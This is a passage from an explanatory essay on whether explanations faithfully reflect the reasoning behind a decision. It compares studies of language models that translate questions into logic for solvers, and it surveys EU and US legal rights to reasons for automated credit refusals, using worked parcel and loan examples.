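Every step is valid, and the sender will read in an accurate retelling that the company is going to hold the parcel. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare rule B with the company's written policy.

Next, plant an error on the way out instead. The rules are correct and the solver answers no, but the model writes:

> No, we won't hold it. Lithium batteries don't count as dangerous goods.

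The answer is right, so the sender has no reason to doubt it and might send the next battery by air. But anyone with the record can find the mistake, because the solver derived that parcel 418 does count as dangerous goods.

### From Logic-LM to soft logic

Two systems from 2023 are early examples of this design. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a model translates a question into symbolic steps, such as a short program, and a solver runs them. The answer therefore comes from the steps shown, but they don't show how the model arrived at its translation. In Logic-LM, a model translates the question into formal logic and uses the solver's error messages to correct its formulas. Those messages can catch a missing bracket, but not a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning.

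In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared Logic-LM with their own method and with ordinary chain of thought. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on 200 problems of each type. The last column is stricter, counting an answer only if it is right and every step in the accompanying reasoning follows from the problem, common sense or earlier steps.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Model writes formal steps itself | Logic-LM | Soft logic | Soft logic, every step correct |
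|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deductions | 98.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Deductions where the answer may be "unknown" | 87.1% | 78.4% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 71.4% |
| Longer, more complex sentences | 74.5% | 64.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 42.2% |
| Constraint puzzles | 76.6% | 69.8% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 67.0% |

The improvement came from the solver, since GPT-5.4 did worse when it wrote formal steps without one than when it reasoned in ordinary sentences. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to chain of thought, though, because Wang and colleagues limited the model's output to 1,000 tokens.

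Wang and colleagues use soft logic to cope with bad translations. An ordinary solver can't give a useful answer if the formal statements contradict each other. They therefore give each statement a weight, exp(−H), where H measures the model's uncertainty about the words it wrote. If the statements conflict, the solver keeps the compatible set with the largest total weight. Suppose a muddled message leads the model to write that a parcel travels by air (weight 0.90), that it travels by lorry (0.41), and that a parcel can travel in only one way (0.82). These can't all be true. Dropping the lorry statement leaves a total of 1.72, more than dropping either of the others, so the solver treats the parcel as travelling by air.

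However, a confident mistranslation gets a high weight, so the weights offer little protection against the faulty rule B. In tests with a small model, giving every statement the same weight worked almost as well. If missing facts leave both answers possible, the solver looks for a fact that would decide between them, such as how the parcel is travelling. The model checks only whether the question or common sense supports that fact.

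The last column of the table matters most to someone who wants an explanation, because it shows that on the longer sentences, nearly half of the right answers came without a fully correct chain of steps. When a translation is too badly damaged for the solver, the system uses ordinary chain of thought instead. With the small model, this happened on 2 of the 200 simple deductions but on more than half of the problems with longer sentences. On those harder problems, about 80% of the answers from the solver were right, compared with 59% of those from chain of thought, so a reader would need to know which method produced their answer.

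### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses a solver to check whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Language models translate the policies into rules in advance, so that staff can correct them. When the chatbot answers a customer, models translate the conversation into premises and a conclusion, and the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

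In one example, an invented park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 fee for using the discount. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting price with credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot tells them this is not enough.

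The solver found a way for the senior to get in, although the chatbot's answer seems right when the senior takes 40% off $37.50 and adds $10, which comes to $35.75 with tax. With 25% off instead, the price is $38.13 before tax, but the senior can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.13 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The service reported that the chatbot's conclusion did not follow, and returned one case in which the senior gets in and one in which they don't. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer. Here the solver's output is itself a useful explanation, because the first case shows the senior how to get in.

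To reduce translation errors, the service translates each answer three times. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so formulas written differently can still agree. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree. An and colleagues tested this on 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

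| Method | Approved answers that follow from the policy (of 1,131) | Approved answers that do not (of 558) | Failed to translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 1 |
| Amazon, three agreeing translations | 169 | 10 | 5 |
| Three agreeing verdicts from a language model, no solver | 366 | 30 | – |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 1,149 |
| LINC, a similar system from 2023 | 75 | 1 | 696 |

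An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, because the 10 wrong approvals are 0.6% of all decisions. By this measure, a service that approved nothing would score 100%. A customer who receives an approved answer would want to know what share of approvals are wrong. In this test it was 10 out of 179, or 5.6%. That share would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes than the test set contained. The service also approved only 15% of the answers it should have approved. An and colleagues accept this because a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to a person, whereas after a wrong approval the company could promise a customer money they aren't owed.

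Correcting the rules by hand helped. Ryanair's refund policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The model translated the opening statement as a rule without exceptions, but also wrote a rule that passengers who are denied boarding can get a refund. The two rules contradict each other for someone denied boarding on a flight that operated, so the solver reported that the situation was impossible and returned both rules. Leaving the flight out of rule B would cause no such contradiction, so a solver wouldn't report the mistake.

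The service at first approved 11 of 44 right answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several hours of corrections to the policy, it approved 20 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. About a third of these test cases had not been used to make the corrections. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends testing the rules with generated scenarios and the translation with sample questions and answers.

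### Translating into logic and back again

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate a rule of Texas law into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. If a solver finds that the two logical versions are not equivalent, at least one of the translations changed the meaning.

| Model | Traffic law, versions equivalent | Wildlife law, versions equivalent |
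|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 67.1% |

A correct first translation could still fail the test because of an error later in the process, so these figures do not mean that about half of the first translations were wrong. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's first translations with the law without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed the test, 13 captured the rule's meaning, as did 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that many failures arose after the first translation. When Claude diagnosed its own failures on traffic law, it attributed 25% to the first translation, 21% to the retelling in English, and 55% to the final translation. The researcher agreed with its diagnosis in 7 of 11 cases.

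Translating exceptions from logic into English caused errors. When a law suspended a duty under some condition, the English version could turn the exception into a positive statement, and the next translation then reversed the exception's meaning. A person reading only the English would have been misled in the same way.

The test also misses some errors. If the first translation leaves out a condition, the English will probably leave it out too, and the two logical versions will match. The faulty rule B would become "dangerous goods need a certificate" in English and pass the test.

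Other mistakes are small and easy to overlook. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a model may write `like` in one formula and `likes` in another, which a solver treats as unrelated. The checklist in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes implications written backwards, negations that apply to the wrong part of a sentence, and possibilities stated as facts. These translation mistakes can also make sound reasoning look wrong when a solver is used to check a model's chain of thought. The system in *SymDiag* (2026) processes each step in two ways and flags conflicts between the results to separate translation errors from reasoning errors.

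*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that no program can determine in general whether a formula matches what a person meant, because only that person knows the intended meaning. The method in *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses linguistic analysis to derive possible readings of a sentence and certifies a formula only if it is equivalent to one of them. This is a narrower guarantee, since the user may have meant a different reading.

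### Cyc and open-ended questions

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue for giving the solver far more knowledge. Their example is Cyc, a project Lenat started in the 1980s. It combines a large collection of explicit facts and rules of thumb with an inference engine that draws conclusions from them. They say even a long argument from such a system can be trustworthy and interpretable, because every step is available and an auditor can trace the source of the knowledge behind it. The record for parcel 417 is less informative because it lists rule B but not the rule's source.

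Many symbolic systems use a simple logic that is fast but can't express much. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc can reason in real time even in higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and relations themselves. This answers the objection that logic is too limited to state what people know.

A more expressive logic still doesn't determine what a question means. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that two different formal translations of a sentence can both be faithful to it. Even documents meant to settle disputes can be ambiguous in this way. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but An and colleagues could not tell whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight.

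Open-ended questions are harder still. If a sender asks whether a parcel is worth insuring, the model has to define "worth" before the solver can start. It might compare the premium with the expected loss, or consider that the parcel contains the sender's only photographs of a relative. That choice could determine the answer, but the derivation would not include the reasons for it.

Lenat and Marcus don't propose using formal derivations for everything, which would be open to this strong objection. They expect trustworthy general AI to combine language models with formal reasoning. Formal derivations work best where people have already agreed on the terms, as with the park's admission fees.

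### Which steps a model chooses to tell

Even when a derivation is correct, someone has to decide which parts the reader needs. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova et al., 2025) tested how well language models do this. It used 150 proofs from automated reasoners, 50 in each of three domains, each with its own reader: a 10th-grade student learning about cells, a 6th-grade student learning about allergens and diets, and a pilot monitoring an autonomous drone. Nine models had to pick up to three key steps, summarise the proof, and write the reader a message of at most 15 to 20 words. Two graduate students did the same tasks without AI.

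One of the drone proofs looks like this in simplified form, with the conclusion at the top and the reasons below it:

```
warning level 5 now
  └─ warning level 5 during the last two seconds
       └─ general warning
            └─ warning of drone damage
                 ├─ rotor p1 is damaged
                 └─ risk of physical damage
                      └─ the drone is unbalanced
```

The human-written message was "Warning! Propeller p1 has detached and drone d is unbalanced!" SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, wrote that the drone "was flagged as warning of drone damage due to 'warningofdronedamage(d)'" and that this had triggered a level 5 warning. This follows the proof, but the pilot can't tell from it what is wrong with the drone. People and GPT-4.1-mini chose the steps about damage as the key ones. GPT-4o-mini and several others chose the top two steps. From those, a reader learns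 only that the warning level is 5 because it was already 5, and that it was 5 because there was a warning.

#### Measuring the distance from the conclusion

To measure this tendency, Jobanputra and colleagues calculated how far the chosen steps were from the conclusion. The depth of a step v, written d(v), is the length of the longest path to it from the conclusion. Dividing by the greatest depth in the proof makes proofs of different sizes comparable, and the score is the average over the k chosen steps:

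score = (1/k) × Σ d(v) / d_max

After the division, the conclusion has a depth of 0 and the deepest starting fact has a depth of 1. In the record for parcel 417, the depths before division are 0 for the hold on line 6, 1 for the need for a certificate on line 5, 2 for the flight on line 2, and 3 for the battery on line 1. Someone who picks the hold and the certificate scores (0 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.17. Someone who picks the flight and the battery scores (2/3 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

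The students averaged about 0.4 and chose steps from nearly every level. Most models chose steps much closer to the conclusion. The gap was largest for drones, where the students averaged at least 0.5.

The score measures a step's position, not its usefulness. SmolLM3-3B came closest to the human average, although it sometimes picked the final conclusion as the most important reason for itself. The human choices are not a neutral standard either, because an expert's feedback on the students' early work brought their choices closer together. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and today's leading models may choose better.

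#### What people thought of the messages

Five people rated messages from four of the models and from the students on a scale up to 5. Jobanputra and colleagues call the first quality in the table faithfulness.

| Writer | Accuracy of retelling | Includes the conclusion and a main reason | Suits the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.96 | 4.47 | 4.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.44 | 3.46 | 3.62 |
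| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.24 | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.54 |

Llama-3.3-70B was the most accurate of the models partly because its messages contained so little information. One was just "Cell derivation from Mus musculus" (the house mouse). Llama-3.1-8B often wrote that two classes were equivalent when the proof showed only that one was part of the other, which is like turning "every lithium battery is dangerous goods" into "lithium batteries and dangerous goods are the same thing".

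The students' summaries scored 4.80 for accuracy, while the best models' summaries scored 4.00. Models also copied technical terms from the proofs, which made their summaries harder to read.

Automatic scores that compare a model's wording with a human text had ranked Llama-3.1-8B among the best models. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* describes a similar problem with a large collection of human-written explanations, where mediocre machine-written explanations scored about as well as the human ones. A developer relying on these scores could choose a model that gets the logic wrong.

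Jobanputra and colleagues also argue that choosing steps near the conclusion makes messages worse. An expert rated messages for 20 drone proofs in which a model had chosen such steps. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 3.4 when it could see its earlier choices and 3.8 when it could not. Mistral-3.2-24B scored 4.1 and 4.2, higher than its average across all domains. The low-rated messages often gave the warning level but left out the cause, which makes the argument plausible. But the study had only one rater and no matching group of messages where the model chose deeper steps, so it can't show that the choice caused the low ratings.

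### A full proof or only its premises

The description logic experiments left open whether readers benefit from a proof's intermediate steps. In a 2026 extension, Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether those steps help a model write messages for readers. GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-3.2-24B wrote one message from the full proof and another from a minimal set of premises. Seven experts compared 120 pairs of messages, 40 from each domain.

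| Domain | Full proof better | Premises better | Tie or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drones | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

For one drone, the model given the full proof warned of a possible crash into a rock ahead. The model given only the premises wrote that the drone was "near rock at position x9y13 with high speed". This description includes all the facts, but the pilot has to work out the danger. The full proof contained a general conclusion that the model could use.

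In biology, general conclusions made the messages less informative. Raters preferred a message that named glioblastoma, a type of brain cancer, to one that called the cells "cancer models". The longer proof had replaced the disease with a broader category before its conclusion, and the model may have used the broader term because it focuses on late steps. The parcel record similarly moves from "lithium battery" to "dangerous goods", which helps a clerk apply the rules but is less informative to the sender. The experts rated the quality of the messages, but the study did not test whether pupils or pilots understood them better.

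### Templates that fix which steps to tell

A developer can prevent the language model from choosing which steps of a proof to include. Jobanputra and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Andrea Colombo and colleagues that explains conclusions about financial data. Fixed templates determine which proof steps appear, and a language model only fills in the templates. When Amazon's service shows policy rules to people who can't read logic, it produces sentences such as "if … then …" entirely from templates, as MYCIN did.

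The explanations in *Explainable agency* also follow fixed rules, which give three levels of detail. The system first removes trivial logic and repeated facts. It then removes the inference rules, leaving the premises and conclusions. Finally, it removes background knowledge, such as the location of a port. At the second level, the parcel explanation would omit the text of rule B but still state that the parcel is dangerous goods, is flying and needs a certificate.

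The researchers recruited five experts with a defence background and 123 people online, 111 of whom they kept for the analysis. Each person compared pairs of explanations for predictions about weather or illegal activity at sea. They generally preferred more detail, up to a point. Putting the trivial logic back made no significant difference to the ratings, and 65% of the online participants who saw that comparison said the longer version added no helpful information.

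Most people wanted to keep the inference rules, which appeared as footnotes and connected the facts to the conclusion. One expert needed the definition of "illegal fishing activities" to understand a prediction, because the legal term covers cases where nobody catches a fish. The preference for keeping the rules fits the auditors' preference for rule rationales in Ye and Johnson's experiment, although these footnotes did not always give the reasons behind the rules.

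Background knowledge was harder to handle with a fixed rule. Participants thought an explanation of a heatwave didn't need to mention that 35 degrees is more than 25. But in a prediction of asthma attacks during a thunderstorm, one participant found the humidity level helpful for understanding how the storm could affect people's breathing. The system removes both facts at the same level because it classifies both as background knowledge. The study measured satisfaction, not whether people made better decisions, so it doesn't show how much either fact would help an operator acting on the prediction.

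## What the law wants explained and what it wants recorded in credit decisions

A company that explains its software's decisions can usually choose which steps to describe. Lenders have less choice, because laws in Europe and the United States entitle people to reasons when they are refused credit. Some of these laws also specify whether a record of the calculation is enough.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

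An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because her automated credit score was too low. The score came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which calls her CK in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the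 ruling. They said the company had complied, although it had supplied nothing new.

CK went back to court, and a Vienna court now had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

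The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account. Together, the account and the list are essentially a derivation record with a way to test it.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a test. The company's information suggested that CK had very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to afford €10 a month. If so, "equal weighting" described a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract, and the explanation was unfaithful, however clear it was.

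The court therefore asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to check that it is accurate, and what happens when a company claims a trade secret.

### Neither the formula nor every step

The Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of its result, mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data concisely and in a form that is easy to understand, even if the system is complicated.

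Under the judgment, neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The expert's list would therefore not have been an adequate explanation alone, even if every item was correct. But nothing in this reasoning stops a company from providing both a record and an explanation.

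The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation clear enough if it told CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This was guidance for one kind of case, and the judgment does not require every company to explain decisions this way.

On accuracy, the ruling gives CK less than the expert proposed. She can use a separate right of access to check that her personal data are correct, and the company must explain any difference between the actual profiling and the result it reported. The explanation must be faithful, but the judgment does not require it to contain enough information for her to verify that herself.

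A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore see the whole formula while CK receives only an explanation. Austria had a law that generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, that law is incompatible with the GDPR.

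The right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit agency's score counts as such a decision if it plays a determining role in the lender's decision. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive sets a lower threshold. Since 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data.

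### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders work under a more specific rule. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. It must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, so "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough.

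The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but it sets no fixed number and cites no research for that figure. The reasons must be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Completeness matters much less. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or explaining why residence matters. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if its connection with repayment is unclear.

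Lenders can use standard reasons, often called reason codes. One sample form in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a checklist of 23, plus a space for others. If none of them matches the actual reason, the lender must not tick the closest one. If it considers only references from banks, for example, it should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The bureau also issued two circulars about AI. Circular 2022-03, as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported, said lenders could not excuse themselves by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) warned lenders that use AI not to rely on checklist reasons that did not specifically and accurately reflect their decisions. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal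 Register (2025) called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still lists both circulars.

It is unclear whether Circular 2022-03 has been replaced. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026 with much the same message. CFPB's *Recent updates* does not list this circular, but the list has gaps. Liput may have confused the two numbers.

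The withdrawals had a limited effect, because the circulars interpreted a rule that is still in force. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to the notice of reasons. The commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for neural networks. But lenders no longer have an explicit warning about AI, and the bureau also said in the 2025 notice that it was cutting back its enforcement.

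### One refusal as a log, as codes and as a letter

Suppose Lena asks an American lender for a $6,000 loan. The lender uses a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and approves anyone with at least 200. All the figures here are invented. The program produces this log:

```
   Factor                    Data                     Band               Points
1. debt payments / income    $1,680 / $4,000 = 42%    36% to 45%           20
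2. time at address           8 months                 under 2 years        10
3. recent credit inquiries   5                        5 or more            15
4. time in job               6 years                  5 years or more      55
5. missed payments           none                     none                 80
6. total                     180                      from 1 to 5
7. refuse                    180 < 200                from 6
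```

(An inquiry is a lender's request to see her credit report, usually because she has applied for a loan or card.)

To turn the log into reasons, the lender has to decide which factors lowered Lena's score the most. Some factors are worth fewer points for everybody, so the lender can't reliably pick the ones that earned her the fewest. The commentary accepts several methods, including comparing her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or with the average for all applicants.

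| Factor | Lena | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 20 | 45 | 48 |
| Time at address | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Credit inquiries | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Time in job | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 80 | 55 | 70 |

Compared with people who just passed, Lena's biggest shortfalls are in debt payments (25 points) and time at her address (20). Compared with all applicants, they are in inquiries (35) and debt payments (28). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore give either pair, although the calculation that refused her is the same. This lender uses the first method and gives three:

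- Excessive obligations in relation to income
- Length of residence
- Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report

It could also write her a letter:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you this loan. Your debt payments take up 42% of your income, which is high. If they had taken up less than 36% and everything else had been the same, we would have approved the loan.

Each form leaves out something that Lena might need.

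| | Log | Reason codes | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data about her | All five items | None | Debt as a share of income |
| What counted against her | Her points, but no averages to compare them with | Three factors | One factor |
| How close she came | 20 points short | Missing | One change that would have been enough |
| Why these factors predict repayment | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The log is a complete record of the calculation, but producing the codes also requires the averages, and producing the letter also requires the points for the next band.

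The data matter most when they are wrong. Suppose the $1,680 includes $280 a month for a car loan that Lena has already paid off. Her real debt payments are $1,400, or 35% of her income, which earns 45 points instead of 20. Her total rises to 205, and she should have got the loan. If she reads only "excessive obligations in relation to income", she may blame her credit cards. With the letter, she can check the 42% figure, and with the log, she can check the exact amount. The American sample forms tell applicants that they can get a free copy of their credit report and dispute mistakes, but Lena would first have to suspect a mistake.

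*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct errors. Under this rule, Lena would see the log's data column, which contains the mistake.

The letter is easier to use than the codes, but it could break Regulation B. If the applicant's time at her address or the inquiries were also principal reasons, the lender must disclose them, even if what the letter says about her debt is true. In the EU, the bare codes would probably be the weaker choice because they do not explain how the lender used her data. The letter is closer to the form the Court of Justice suggested, but the lender would also have to tell her which other personal data it used.

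### What would have changed the result

The letter's last sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. SmarterArticles credits a 2018 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell with popularising the idea. If f is the system and x is the applicant's data, the usual aim is to find data x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

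where d measures how different the two sets of data are. In words, it looks for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval.

A lender can look for such a change by altering the data and running the system again, even if nobody can explain how the system works. This makes the method attractive for neural networks, which have no column of points to print. The result is a true statement about what the system would do. People in the experiment by Silva and colleagues also rated counterfactuals highest, although counterfactuals did not measurably improve their answers.

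The difficulty is in deciding what counts as the smallest change. On Lena's scorecard, three or four inquiries earn 30 points, one or two earn 45, and two to five years at an address earn 30. That gives several possibilities:

| Single change | New total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments at 35% of income | 205 | Approve |
| Two years at her address | 200 | Approve |
| Four inquiries instead of five | 195 | Refuse |
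| Two inquiries instead of five | 210 | Approve |

The lender has to decide whether seven percentage points of debt are a smaller change than 16 more months at an address, because no formula can settle it. It does so by choosing d, which also determines the advice Lena receives. The lender could tell her about all three changes that work, but with a few dozen factors instead of five, the list would soon become too long to be useful.

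A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. Lena might take a new job that pays $4,800 a month, which would bring her debt payments down to 35% of her income. But she would then have been in her job for less than a year, which earns 20 points on the scorecard instead of her current 55. Her new total would be 180 + 25 − 35 = 170, lower than before. The letter did say that everything else had to stay the same, but few people would think of their six years in the old job. This matters less if Lena wants to contest the refusal, which is the purpose the Court of Justice had in mind, because the letter tells her that the 42% made the difference, and that is what she needs to know.

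### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires both a record and an explanation for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records are meant to make its operation traceable, so that companies and authorities can monitor it and identify risks.

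An event log is not necessarily a derivation record. A neural network's log could contain the time, the model version, Lena's data and the score, but not how the network computed the score from the data. An auditor could use the log to find out which model was used and to rerun the case, but not to find the reason Lena was refused.

Under Article 86, a person can request an explanation if a decision that relies on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to SmarterArticles, the organisation using the system must then explain clearly what part the AI played and what the decision was mainly based on. This includes what happened outside the software, so if a bank employee saw Lena's score and could have approved the loan anyway, the bank should tell Lena. That information would not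 appear in the scoring log or the reason codes.

The logging duty does not apply to credit scoring yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the duties in Chapter III, which contains Article 12, now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Credit scoring belongs to that group.

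The date for Article 86 is less clear, because the article is in a different chapter. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new date as applying to the stand-alone systems, which suggests that the right to an explanation is in practice postponed with them. On a narrower reading, only the duties in Chapter III were postponed, and Article 86 has applied since its original date of 2 August 2026. The difference matters little to a refused borrower, because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already provide a right to an explanation.

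### When a short reason misleads

SmarterArticles argues that companies can satisfy all these rules with "hollow" explanations that are correct, legally defensible and almost useless to the person who receives them. It reports several papers from 2026 with similar conclusions. In one, the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". In another, three researchers in Germany show that people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong.

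Lena's case supports part of this criticism. Her reason codes are accurate, but they don't show the data error that led the lender to deny her loan. If the lender had given only two reasons, its choice of method would also have determined which two she saw. She would be unlikely to notice what was missing, since people in the experiment by Park and colleagues overlooked missing steps far more often than contradictions.

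Defenders of short reasons have a good argument against sending everyone the log. The Court of Justice rejected a full list of steps because people could not use it, and a real scoring system might have hundreds of steps where Lena's has seven. But this does not justify leaving out the figures, because adding "42%" to a reason code takes almost no space and would let Lena find the mistake.

Another reply is that the applicant does not have to catch every error, because an auditor or a court can read the full record. Liput advises lenders to document how they translate a model's output into reasons for customers, so that reviewers can check the translation independently. For a scorecard, a program can easily do this by recalculating the shortfalls from the log and comparing them with the codes in the letter. With a neural network, reviewers would first have to agree on how to measure each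 factor's influence.

The protection also depends on someone checking. In the United States, the bureau that oversees lenders has announced that it will do less enforcement. In Europe, a regulator and an Austrian court had sided with CK by 2019, but judges were still deciding what the company had to tell her more than five years later, and few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for that long.

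The German researchers' objection is harder to answer because it also applies to the log. Lena can use the log to show that the lender broke its own rules by counting a loan she had repaid, but not to show that the rules are bad. To find out whether eight months at an address makes someone a worse risk, she would need data on thousands of borrowers, which her file doesn't contain. Applicants learn from American sample letters only that the points reflect the repayment histories of large numbers of customers.

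An auditor with the logs and information about applicants' ethnicity could also find discrimination that no single letter could reveal. If people from one ethnic group move house more often, points for time at an address will count against them more often, even though ethnicity is not on the scorecard. In the United States such a finding now carries less legal weight, because one of the changes of July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral rule could be discriminatory because of its results.
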